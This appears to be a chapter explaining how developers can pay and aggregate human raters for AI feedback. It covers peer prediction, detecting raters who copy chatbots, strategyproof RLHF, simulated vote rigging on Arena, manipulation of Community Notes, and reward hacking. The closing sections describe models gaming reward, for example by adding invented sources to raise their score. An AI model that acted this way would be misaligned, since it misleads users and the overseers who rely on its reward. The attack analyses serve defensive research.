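The tests for drift can catch a rater who has become careless, and a developer can also pay raters in a way that encourages them to stay careful. A rater on a fixed fee per label earns more per hour by guessing, always picking the longer answer or pasting the question into a chatbot. Anchor items discourage this, but someone has to supply their trusted labels. Peer prediction needs no trusted labels, because it pays each rater according to a statistical comparison with other raters' reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the idea under that name in 2005.

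### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest version pays a rater $1 whenever their label matches another rater's. Suppose two raters each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree 68% of the time, so honest work earns each of them an average of 68 cents a label. If both always choose the first answer, they agree every time and each earn $1 a label without reading anything.

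Rewarding raters simply for agreeing can also penalize a lone honest rater. Suppose raters mark single answers as acceptable or not, 90% of the answers are acceptable, and each rater is again right 80% of the time. When a careful rater judges an answer unacceptable, a careful colleague will agree only 38% of the time, because most answers are acceptable and her judgement may be wrong. She can expect to earn more by reporting "acceptable", which will match her colleague's label 62% of the time.

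### A bonus and a penalty

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed giving a rater a bonus for matching a peer's label on the same answer and subtracting a penalty for matching that peer's label on a different answer. If everyone always gives the same label, each rater always gets both the bonus and the penalty, and they cancel out.

The rater who found an answer unacceptable now does better by saying so. Her peer gives that label to the same answer 38% of the time, but to a randomly chosen answer only 26% of the time, so at $1 a match she gains about 12 cents on average. If she reports "acceptable" instead, her peer's label matches hers 62% of the time on the same answer and 74% of the time on a randomly chosen one, so she loses about 12 cents on average.

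This works when the answers are independent and look alike in advance. Preference labels don't meet that condition, because comparisons that share an answer are related. For instance, if A beats B, A probably has a better chance of beating C.

### Three raters and three answers

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this relationship into the payment rule. They need three answers to the same prompt and one comparison from each of three raters. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A. Each report, r, is +1 if the rater prefers the first answer named and −1 otherwise. Rater 1 earns

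payment = r₁ × r₂ − r₁ × r₃

This is 2 if rater 1 matches only rater 2, −2 if rater 1 matches only rater 3, and 0 if raters 2 and 3 gave the same report.

To see why honest raters should match rater 2 more often, suppose the three answers' Bradley-Terry scores are one point apart and nobody knows their order in advance. If A really is better than B, there are three possible orders:

| True order, best first | Chance that C beats B | Chance that C beats A |
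|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 88% | 73% |
| A, C, B | 73% | 27% |
| A, B, C | 27% | 12% |

A rater who prefers A to B has evidence that A is better. Wherever C ranks, it is then more likely to beat B than to beat A, so she should expect rater 2 to agree with her more often than rater 3 does. Averaged over all orders, rater 2 agrees with her 58% of the time and rater 3 agrees 42% of the time, and honest raters earn about 0.33 per comparison. Each rater earns exactly zero if all three always report +1, and zero on average if they flip coins.

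The argument requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A beats C more reliably than A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. Without it, honest raters can lose out under the payment rule. If raters picked the better of two neighbouring answers 90% of the time but preferred the best answer to the worst only 60% of the time, an honest rater would lose about 0.21 per comparison. Raters who like detail but reject very long answers could behave a little like this.

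Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanism is "symmetrically strongly truthful", which means two things. First, honesty is an equilibrium, so a rater who expects the others to be honest earns less on average by doing anything else. Second, no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more than honesty, and the only other one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think. Such a reversal doesn't show up in the payments, just as it doesn't show up in the correlations used to estimate reliability, so the developer again needs a few anchor items or other outside knowledge. The second guarantee doesn't cover equilibria in which raters follow different strategies, which Chen and colleagues consider unlikely because they would take complex coordination.

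Few raters would accept a job in which they can owe money, so a developer could add 2 to every payment, which doesn't change which report pays best. A rater who always picks the first answer then earns 2 and an honest one about 2.33, so the developer has to make each point worth enough that the extra 0.33 compensates for the effort of reading. The comparisons also have to form triangles, as the three above do. Chen and colleagues show that completing the triangles multiplies the number of comparisons by at most six.

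### Sushi and Lady Gaga

Chen and colleagues calculated the payments their method would have produced on two existing datasets. The first contains 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The main test used 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had taken more than five minutes over their rankings. For each woman, the researchers drew three kinds of sushi and two other people 100 times and averaged the payments. The average payment was 0.137, and 76% of the women had a positive average. When random answers replaced everyone's rankings, only about half did. Replacing just one person's rankings with random answers also tended to lower that person's payments.

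Restricting the test to similar people made little difference. Across all 5,000 people, the average was 0.138 and 78.5% came out ahead. This is encouraging because the data only partly satisfied the theory's strong transitivity condition, which held in 69% of the possible sets of three sushi in the main group and 77% in the full dataset.

But nearly a quarter of the women did not have a positive total after 100 comparisons, even though they reported their real tastes. Single payments vary so much that a rater with the average result would need roughly 400 comparisons for her total to be two standard errors above zero. Some of the women probably also had unusual tastes, in which case more comparisons wouldn't help them.

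The second dataset covers 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. Here the payment rule gave a bonus for matching a friend on whether they listened to an artist and a penalty for matching someone who wasn't a friend. For Lady Gaga, the average payment was 0.37 and 76% of users had positive payments. For the Beatles, the average was 0.137 and 68.5% had positive payments. The principle therefore extends beyond comparisons if the evaluator can identify one peer who is more likely to agree with the rater than another. Nobody earned these payments in either test, so the results can't show whether raters would work harder for them.

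### Scoring whole rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, a follow-up by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), asks each rater to rank several answers. For every pair of answers that two raters have both ranked, each rater gains a point if they put the pair in the same order and loses one if they don't. The scheme rewards agreement with no separate penalty, so the developer shuffles the answers independently for each rater to stop everyone from ranking them in the order shown. Raters who all keep the displayed order then match only by chance and average zero points.

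The new method gives a stronger guarantee. If the other raters are honest, ranking honestly gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as ranking dishonestly. *Carrot and Stick* guarantees only a higher average payment, which may not be enough for a rater who loses the job if her score falls below a cutoff. The new method also allows some raters to be more accurate than others. But it requires at least two people to rank the same pair, whereas the earlier method can pay a rater for a pair that nobody else has compared.

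In simulations that met the theory's assumptions, honest answers earned more than dishonest ones at every threshold. On the sushi data, they earned more only over most of the range of thresholds. Payments also reflected quality, since a person's average payment fell as the researchers made more random swaps in that person's sushi ranking.

### Conditions that raters may not meet

Both methods assume that raters share a prior, meaning that they start with the same expectations about the answers and about how other people will judge them. This is plausible when raters are all trying to apply one standard, but less so when they have different tastes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer caveats and 30% have the opposite preferences. In the three-answer example, an honest member of the minority would lose about 0.13 per comparison, and she could gain 0.13 by reporting the opposite of what she thinks.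 Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of an early adopter of new phones whose pay depends on two people who prefer familiar ones. A developer who used these methods to measure public opinion would therefore give the minority a financial reason to misreport their views.

The methods also assume that raters don't communicate. If they share a group chat, they can agree to pick the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. Shuffling doesn't prevent this because the rule depends on the text. Chen and colleagues suggest also rephrasing the answers for each rater, which would break the rule but could change which answer is better.

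The hardest condition to meet is that no easy-to-judge shared cue predicts other raters' reports better than honest judgement does. Answer length is such a cue, and raters can settle on it without communicating. If all three raters in the example prefer the longer answer, they earn about 0.67 per comparison, twice as much as honest raters. This is because the payment mainly rewards reports that fit one consistent order, and length produces a perfectly consistent one. If length is unrelated to quality, a rater who judges honestly while the others follow length earns nothing on average. Ranking has the same weakness. With three answers, honest raters would average about one point, while raters who all ranked by length would get the maximum of three.

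This doesn't contradict the proofs, which consider only reports based on a rater's own judgement of quality. The 2026 paper acknowledges this limit, giving the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. Both methods also assume that raters care only about their pay, but some raters would give up money to change the result.

### When checking a few labels works better

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argue that peer prediction is generally vulnerable to cues that take little effort to observe. If raters can coordinate on such a cue, there will be an equilibrium in which nobody evaluates the items carefully. An evaluator can eliminate this equilibrium by checking some labels against trusted ones. But an evaluator with trusted labels can also drop the peer payments, pay according to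 accuracy on the checked labels and pay a flat fee for the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that this simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks than a large class of peer-prediction methods.

Peer payments can make the problem worse because they reward raters for following the shared cue. Suppose a rater values the effort of careful reading at 10 cents per label. Careful raters match the developer's label 80% of the time, and raters who judge by length match it 55% of the time. If the developer pays $2 for each match on a checked label, careful work earns an extra 50 cents per check on average, so checking 20% of labels is enough to cover the effort.

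If the developer adds peer payments and the other raters label by length, a rater who stops doing so loses 20 cents a label. The spot checks then have to make up for 30 cents instead of 10, so the developer has to check 60% of the labels. With spot checks alone, careful work pays no matter what the other raters do, so raters don't need to guess each other's behaviour or share a prior.

Spot checks are the better choice for our developer, who has a standard and can apply it to a sample of answers. The developer can use one trusted label to check every rater who sees the same answer. But the trusted labels must be right more often than the cue.

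Peer prediction makes more sense when no trusted labels exist, such as when the developer wants to know which of two jokes people find funnier. Checking labels against the developer's own taste would teach raters to imitate the developer. The method still needs raters with reasonably similar tastes, and the developer should remove obvious cues, for example by having raters compare answers of equal length.

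### When the shared cue is a chatbot

A language model gives raters a much better cue than length, because it can answer almost any question and its answers often match what careful people would say. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models in a text summarisation task. Software that looks for machine-written prose can't detect this when raters answer only by clicking.

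Their method asks whether raters agree with each other in ways that a model's answers don't explain:

1. The developer has a language model label the same questions.
2. The developer groups the questions by the model's label, so that all those it labelled "A is better" are together.
3. Within each group, a rater earns a bonus for matching a peer on the same question and pays a penalty for matching that peer on a different question.

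If two raters always copy the developer's model, they give the same label to every question in a group, and the bonus and penalty cancel out. Honest raters can still earn something. Suppose A is better on 75% of the questions in the "A is better" group, and honest raters are right 80% of the time. Two honest raters then agree 68% of the time on the same question, but only 54.5% of the time on different questions. The 13.5-point difference comes from what they know beyond the model's label.

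Real copiers may use a different model from the developer's, or get a different answer from the same one. Zhang and colleagues therefore need assumptions about how much the developer's labels explain the copied ones. Ruling out every form of cheating requires that, once the developer's label is known, a copied label gives almost no further information about the truth or about other copied labels. A weaker assumption is enough to rule out simpler cheating, in which a rater works honestly on some questions and copies or guesses on the rest. Two honest raters' labels only have to be more closely related than two copied labels are, or than an honest label and a copied one.

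They tested these assumptions with five models, including GPT-4, on 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 comparisons between language models' answers. The strong assumption generally failed, because even separate answers from the same model remained related after conditioning. The weaker assumption generally held when the developer and the copiers used the same model. In the comparisons, before conditioning, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. Conditioning on a second set of GPT-4 labels reversed that order.

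To test detection, they replaced some raters with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen original rater gets a better score than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Plain agreement | Dawid-Skene | Bonus and penalty | With conditioning |
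|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Comparing models' answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning helped only a little with the comments but a lot with the comparisons, the task closest to our developer's. In the worst tenth of trials on the comparisons, the other three methods scored 0.43 or less, so they ranked cheaters above real raters more often than not. The corresponding figure for the conditioned method was 0.77. The developer could have the model label only half of the questions, which was usually enough to beat the method without conditioning. When all the cheaters guessed or favoured one label, Dawid-Skene and other older methods often did better.

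These results probably overstate how well the method works, since the cheaters copied the same model the developer used. The method also can't distinguish a copier from an honest rater who agrees with the model on everything, because both would score about zero. As models get better at predicting human judgements, honest raters will have less to add, and their scores will fall towards the copiers'. I would use a low score as a reason to look more closely at a rater's work, but not as proof of cheating.

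### Suggestions that change honest labels

Raters can also repeat a model's opinion without cheating, because some developers show them a model's suggested label to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with 410 annotators in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Their main task used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote with the themes it mentioned. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw a model's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted.

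The annotators often accepted the suggestions, which moved the labels significantly towards the model's. The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators without them took an average of 54 seconds per quote, and those who saw GPT-4's took 66 to 79, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers.

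The shift matters most when a developer uses the labels to evaluate a model. Schroeder and colleagues found that models scored significantly higher when evaluated against labels that people had produced with the models' help. Attention checks wouldn't have revealed the problem, because annotators failed 11.6% of them overall and the failure rate didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Peer payments wouldn't correct it either, because they reward people for reporting what they believe, and the suggestion may have changed that. If everyone sees the same suggestion, paying for agreement gives them another reason to accept it. A developer who wants independent judgements should collect them before showing any suggestions, at least for the labels used in testing.

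### Paying language models to be honest

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen, January 2026) uses peer prediction to score language models rather than human raters. The method suits questions that are too hard for the available judges. A small model estimates how likely one model is to give a certain answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer to the same question. The second model's score is the increase in log-probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 50%, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. An empty or misleading answer should raise the estimate less.

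Qiu and colleagues used these scores as the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful. The training recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the small model had only 135 million parameters. They also compared peer prediction with ordinary judge models, using models of up to 405 billion parameters. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at size differences of more than 100 times.

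The guarantee of honesty again relies on a shared prior, here between the models being scored and the small model. Models with different training may not meet that condition. If similar training has taught several models the same false claim, repeating it helps to predict what the others will say, so the method can reward a shared mistake.

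## Strategic raters and coordinated votes

Payments influence only raters who care about money. Some raters care more about the result, perhaps because they want a chatbot to share their politics or a friend's model to top a leaderboard. They may use strategic reporting, which means trying to change the aggregated result by giving a label they don't believe.

A lone strategic rater can exaggerate, but she has only one set of labels, so a developer can limit her influence with an aggregation rule that extreme reports hardly affect. In a colluding group, real people agree on how to vote. Each person's labels may look normal, so the developer has to look for patterns across people. One person with many accounts can produce the same labels as a colluding group, but identity checks work better against fake accounts because it is hard for one person to pass them many times.

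### Rules that reward honesty

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters report. Most voting rules are not strategyproof. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24. Nine of the 23 voters prefer B to C and C to A. If two of them rank C last instead, C falls to 23 points and B wins. Standard reward models also rank outputs by Borda count, so raters can have a similar incentive to mark down their favourite's closest rival.

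In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is hard to avoid. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the same person's first choice always wins.

Relaxing any of these conditions makes a strategyproof rule possible. With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof. If the rule may use chance, it can draw a voter at random and follow her first choice. If people's preferences have a simple enough structure, taking a median can work.

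Suppose five raters think an answer deserves scores of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The mean and the median are both 60. If the rater who thinks 70 reports 100, the mean rises to 66, which is closer to what she wants, but the median stays at 60. She can only move the median by reporting less than 60, which would lower it. If the rater who thinks 50 reports 100, the median rises to 65, further from her own view. Under the median, nobody gains by lying as long as each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to her own score.

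However, the median doesn't protect against extra accounts. If the rater who thinks 70 opens four more accounts and reports 70 from each, the median becomes 70.

### What one rater can do to a reward model

Raters can exaggerate even when they compare answers instead of scoring them, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from its consistency. If a rater picks her favourite answer 95% of the time when she would naturally pick it 73% of the time, the estimated gap between the two answers' scores triples.

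*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to influence the final model. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer wants the highest average reward across raters.

They show with a small example that existing methods are open to manipulation. Rater 1 cares only about one feature, called detail here, and rater 2 only about the other, caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on caution. With honest labels, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to give A, and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 instead labels as if she disliked caution as much as she likes detail, her apparent reward from A is 0, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the model learns to give B. Rater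 1 then gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because a rater who seems to get nothing from A looks like the person who most needs protection.

In the worst case, one strategic rater can make an answer win that is worth almost nothing to anyone, including her. Suppose the other raters care only about one feature, the strategic rater cares only about a second, and nobody cares about a third. Answer A is excellent on the first feature, while answer B has a lot of the third and a little of the second. If the strategic rater labels as if she cared only about the third feature, B wins and she gets the little she values in it. This example is extreme because the other raters' preferences are so weak that the strongest preference one rater can claim outweighs all of them combined.

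Making the rule strategyproof can also lower the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. Suppose one of ten raters values A at 1 and B at just under 1, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. If the first rater is the dictator, whose preference alone decides the output, the model gives A, for a total reward of 1, when B would have given almost 10. This is the worst case, and the usual loss may be smaller.

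### A median for reward models

To avoid that cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions that take the problem outside the theorem. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights separately from her own labels, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Consider every set of medians that the margins of error allow, and choose the model whose worst result across these sets is best.

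If three raters' true weights on caution are 0, 1 and 1, and the first reports −1 instead, the median is still 1.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can let a rater gain slightly by misreporting her preferences. The most she can gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she labels, so four times as many labels halve it. The bound also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the model might learn to do, including behaviour far from optimal, because a false report could push the model toward such behaviour.

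The main assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without changing the others. This fails if, for example, more detail always means a longer answer. A rater may then gain by misreporting her preference about length to get more detail. The rewards must also be weighted sums of features known in advance, which is a strong assumption for prose.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the highest average reward as the numbers of raters and labels grow. Their proof relies on the median weight being close to the mean weight when there are many raters, which isn't true when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −10, the median is 1 and the mean is −3.4, however many raters there are. Exaggerating has little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how extreme a report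 is, but for the same reason, raters who really do care ten times as much get no extra influence.

### When raters control only the direction

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary pooled training. A rater who would naturally pick A 73% of the time can exaggerate by always picking it. But a rater who already picks her favourite every time cannot express a stronger preference, because she controls only the direction of each choice.

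On average, a reward model trained on pooled labels provably has the same effect as a lottery that draws a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. This lottery becomes strategyproof as raters become perfectly consistent, because each label then shifts the model's average behaviour by a fixed amount towards the chosen answer. A rater therefore does best by always choosing the answer she prefers.

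This doesn't contradict the earlier examples of manipulation, because they involve rules that always give the winning answer. Under the lottery, if 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, the model gives A 60% of the time. A developer who optimises harder, so that the model always gives the higher-scoring answer, loses the guarantee. The proof also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the training questions resemble those the model will face in use.

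The lottery can also greatly reduce welfare. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred A by 1 point and 40% preferred B by 10. The lottery gives an average utility of 1.96, compared with 4 for always giving B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost total in the worst case, but they found only limited losses in four real datasets, including one in which 2,387 people chose between language models' answers.

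Neither this result nor the median limits how many labels one person can supply. In the lottery, someone who secretly controls 10% of the labels decides 10% of the outcomes.

### Fraudulent votes on Arena

A public leaderboard is particularly exposed to fake accounts because anyone can vote and a high rank is good publicity. The answers are anonymous, so a cheater first has to work out which model wrote each one. Two research teams found in 2025 that fairly simple classifiers can often do this.

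Both teams added simulated fraudulent votes to about 1.7 million historical votes and recalculated the ranking, without casting any on the live site. Both had warned Arena in 2024, and Arena said at the time of the first study that it knew of no real attempts at fraud.

The first team, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), included some of Arena's developers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, they assumed that the cheater identifies the target model correctly 95% of the time. Raising a top-five model by one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, and raising one near the bottom took between 126 and 213. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the cheater had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because most of the pairs Arena drew didn't include that model.

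*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cheater can also promote a target model by voting on pairs that don't include it. The Bradley-Terry fit links all the scores, so a vote between two other models can slightly change the target's position. With 20,000 fraudulent votes under ideal conditions, voting on every pair raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the cheater voted only on pairs that included the target. Many of these gains were far from the top of the ranking. In one set of tests, the target began in 92nd place out of 129.

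### How well the defences worked

| Defence | Result in simulation | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who give the same vote 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy | Cheaters who varied their votes |
| Flag users whose votes differ from ordinary users' | Caught cheaters who voted at random on other pairs | Cheaters who followed the public ranking on other pairs. For another strategy, casting about 20% ordinary votes cut detection to 20% |
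| Publish slightly altered scores | Exposed cheaters who copied the public ranking, more reliably with larger alterations | Cheaters whose votes don't depend on the published scores |
| Discard votes that contradict the expected result | Cut the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven | Most of the gain |

The test for unusual users calculates how probable a person's votes would be if they came from an ordinary visitor. Suppose visitors pick a certain model in 30% of its comparisons. The probability that an ordinary visitor picks it four times out of four is 0.8%, so a test at the 1% level flags a user who does. Three out of three has a probability of 2.7%, which is too high to be flagged. The test is therefore weak against anyone who spreads votes over many accounts.

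It also flags about 1% of honest users. If a million people vote and 1,000 of them are cheating, it flags about 10,000 honest people. Even if it caught every cheater, about ten out of every eleven flagged users would be innocent, so a flag is a better reason to ask for further verification than to ban someone.

Discarding unlikely votes has a different drawback. The strictest version of the filter drops every win by a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning according to the current scores. If a model really wins 25% of its comparisons with another, the filter deletes all those wins, and the model appears to lose every time. That is a large distortion for a defence that still left the cheater with most of the gain.

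Logins, rate limits and CAPTCHAs make fraud more expensive rather than detecting it, so they have no detection rate. If each account could submit only 100 prompts, the 45,000 prompts above would take 450 accounts. Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users when the first study appeared, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. The vote counts from the simulations therefore don't measure how hard it would be to cheat on the live site.

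Huang, Nasr and colleagues also suggest rejecting repeated prompts, which would force a cheater to train a new classifier for each one. They estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts, compared with about $440 in total without any defences. But Min and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly identified the model behind 161 of 180 answers from the live site to prompts it had not seen. Although those answers came from only three models, the result suggests that rejecting repeated prompts would add much less than $99,000 to the cheater's costs.

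Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that no defence will stop a rich enough adversary, who could hire people to vote. Arena can still limit the damage by combining defences. Logins and rate limits force a cheater either to pay for many accounts or to cast enough votes from each one for the statistical tests to detect the cheating.

### Bad raters on Community Notes

The bridging formula behind Community Notes makes fake accounts less useful, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. One study has examined how well the formula resists attempts to suppress good notes, and another has examined attempts to promote poor ones.

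Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. The raters included some "bad" ones, who marked down notes they recognised as helpful.

When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the only notes that appeared were unhelpful. The algorithm filters out raters who match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked well while bad raters were rare, but at about 12% they influenced enough verdicts to pass as reliable. Similarly, in the copying example, two raters who always agreed made the good rater look unreliable.

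When bad raters targeted only one side's notes, they had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were almost unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or rated mostly one side's notes, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes while making up as little as 5% of all raters.

About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 5% of raters would be about 58,000 people, though fewer are active at any one time. The simulated bad raters saw a random selection of notes, like everyone else. A real group would probably concentrate on the notes it cared about, which could make it more effective but also easier to detect.

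Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that appear. In their simulation, this share fell from about 20% to 1% for the targeted side. To use this signal, X would need an independent way to decide which side a note belongs to, because bad raters also distort the algorithm's estimates. A fall also wouldn't prove manipulation, since one side might simply have started writing worse notes.

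The simulations also produced serious errors without any bad raters. Even under favourable conditions, about 30–40% of helpful notes didn't appear, and the share rose above 80% when honest raters differed greatly in leniency. A helpful note's failure to appear is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

### Lifting poor notes over the threshold

Bridging uses rating histories to identify which raters disagree with each other. A group can therefore build up histories that make its accounts look like political opponents, then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues studied this problem in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

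Selvam and colleagues calculated how many extra ratings would lift real notes over the threshold of 0.40, using notes that were less than two weeks old and had at least ten ratings. Of the notes that scored below the median of 0.24, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings if the group's accounts could take any position on the political scale. The figure was 7.0% within the narrower range that simulated accounts reached. Of the notes in the bottom quarter, at most 1.0% needed fewer than ten. The algorithm assigns these scores, so some low-scoring notes may have been accurate but short of support.

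They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The note's intercept is the value, at the political centre, of a line fitted to its ratings. Suppose the centre is 0, raters at −0.5 all give the note 1, and a rater at −1 gives it 0. Ignoring the penalty on large values, the line through these points reaches 2 at the centre. A monitor that checks only for suspicious positive ratings would therefore miss some manipulation.

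Four of the authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern there. They know the system well and published a weakness in their own product, but they also have an interest in showing that it is now safe. The 10.7% figure covers only the core formula. It leaves out several safeguards that X uses:

- X looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar rating patterns. It can drop their ratings or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change a lot.
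- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then score too low need more ratings.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. This adds little protection here, because the fake accounts already appear to come from both sides.

A note that reaches the threshold also becomes more visible, and honest users may then vote it back down.

After the analysis, X introduced another check. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. A group can't choose which notes X will ask it to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes. This figure is calculated from a cost model and is not a measured detection rate. As Selvam and colleagues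 describe it, the check can only stop a note from appearing, so it would not restore the helpful notes that bad raters suppressed in Truong and colleagues' study.

### Collusion or sincere agreement?

Suppose 30 of our developer's raters always prefer answers that recommend a certain accounting program. The program's maker may be paying them, or they may be accountants who use the program and like it. Their labels on these answers would be the same either way, so the developer needs other evidence to tell whether they are being paid.

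The timing of labels is easy to check but ambiguous. Thirty labels in ten minutes suggest a common trigger, but honest people also respond when somebody shares a link. The Telegram followers who rated down the note about Jacqueline Kennedy may have sincerely disliked it. Timing is more useful for detecting careless voting or fake accounts. Someone who labels a 400-word answer after two seconds hasn't read it, and 30 accounts that take turns and never overlap may belong to one person.

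Shared rating histories are more informative, provided the developer allows for ordinary agreement. If people with similar views agree on 80% of items, two of them have about a 0.013% chance of agreeing on all of 40 shared items. But 1,000 raters form almost 500,000 pairs, so if every pair had 40 items in common, about 66 pairs would agree completely by chance. The developer should therefore look for larger groups that agree repeatedly, especially on subjects unrelated to their common interest, since real accountants would probably disagree about recipes or poetry. Selvam and colleagues note that a group becomes easier to detect as it reuses the same accounts, so its first campaign is the hardest to catch.

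The developer could test the suspected motive directly by including five anchor pairs in which one answer recommends the program for a task it can't perform. Ordinary anchors may not help, because a paid rater can label everything unrelated to the program honestly. Suppose sincere users would choose the bad recommendation 20% of the time and paid raters 80% of the time. A paid rater is then 64 times as likely as a sincere user to choose it in exactly four of the five pairs. But if one rater in 100 is paid, the probability that a rater with this result is paid is only 39%. The evidence is much stronger if most of the 30 do the same, unless they share an honest misconception about what the program can do.

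The developer can often avoid judging motives by asking randomly chosen raters about the same answers. A campaign by 30 people will have little influence on such a sample if the pool is large. But the sample can outvote a small group that is right, such as accountants who have noticed that a rival program miscalculates a tax. The developer should ask the group for its reasons and check any factual claims before discarding its labels.

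## Reward hacking against human feedback

Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour that the evaluator did not want. It can happen even when every rater is honest, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score. For example, the users of the chatbot that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" had sent their hearts sincerely, but training still produced a habit that nobody had asked for.

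Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a narrower definition of reward hacking, which requires that optimising the measured score lowers the model's expected performance by the true standard. A model whose answers become more accurate but needlessly long might be better overall, so it would meet only the broader definition, which covers the padding because the evaluator never wanted it.

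### One behaviour, three causes

Suppose our developer's question-answering model starts adding invented sources to its answers, and its reward rises. This could happen for three reasons:

- The reward model is wrong about answers unlike those it has labels for. It learned from real citations that sources are good, and no labelled answer contained a fake one.
- The raters are fooled. They have seen answers with fake sources and approved of them without looking the sources up.
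- The signal measures something other than the developer's intent. Raters reported accurately which answer looked more thorough, but the developer wanted to know which was true.

The developer can find out why answers with fake sources earn high rewards by showing raters 100 of them, each beside a copy without the source. If raters working at their normal speed reject the answers with fake sources, the reward model is at fault. If they reject them only after the developer has them look up the sources, they were fooled. If they still approve after finding that a source doesn't exist, they are applying a different standard from the developer's.

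Better aggregation does little for any of these problems. When the reward model has no relevant labels, the developer can get them by labelling the new answers, but not by reweighting the old labels. When answers fool raters, aggregation helps only if some raters aren't fooled and the developer can identify them. When the signal measures the wrong thing, the developer has to change the question.

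### The overoptimisation law

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy score past the point where the true objective stops rising and starts to fall. Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true preferences. They called it the "gold" model.
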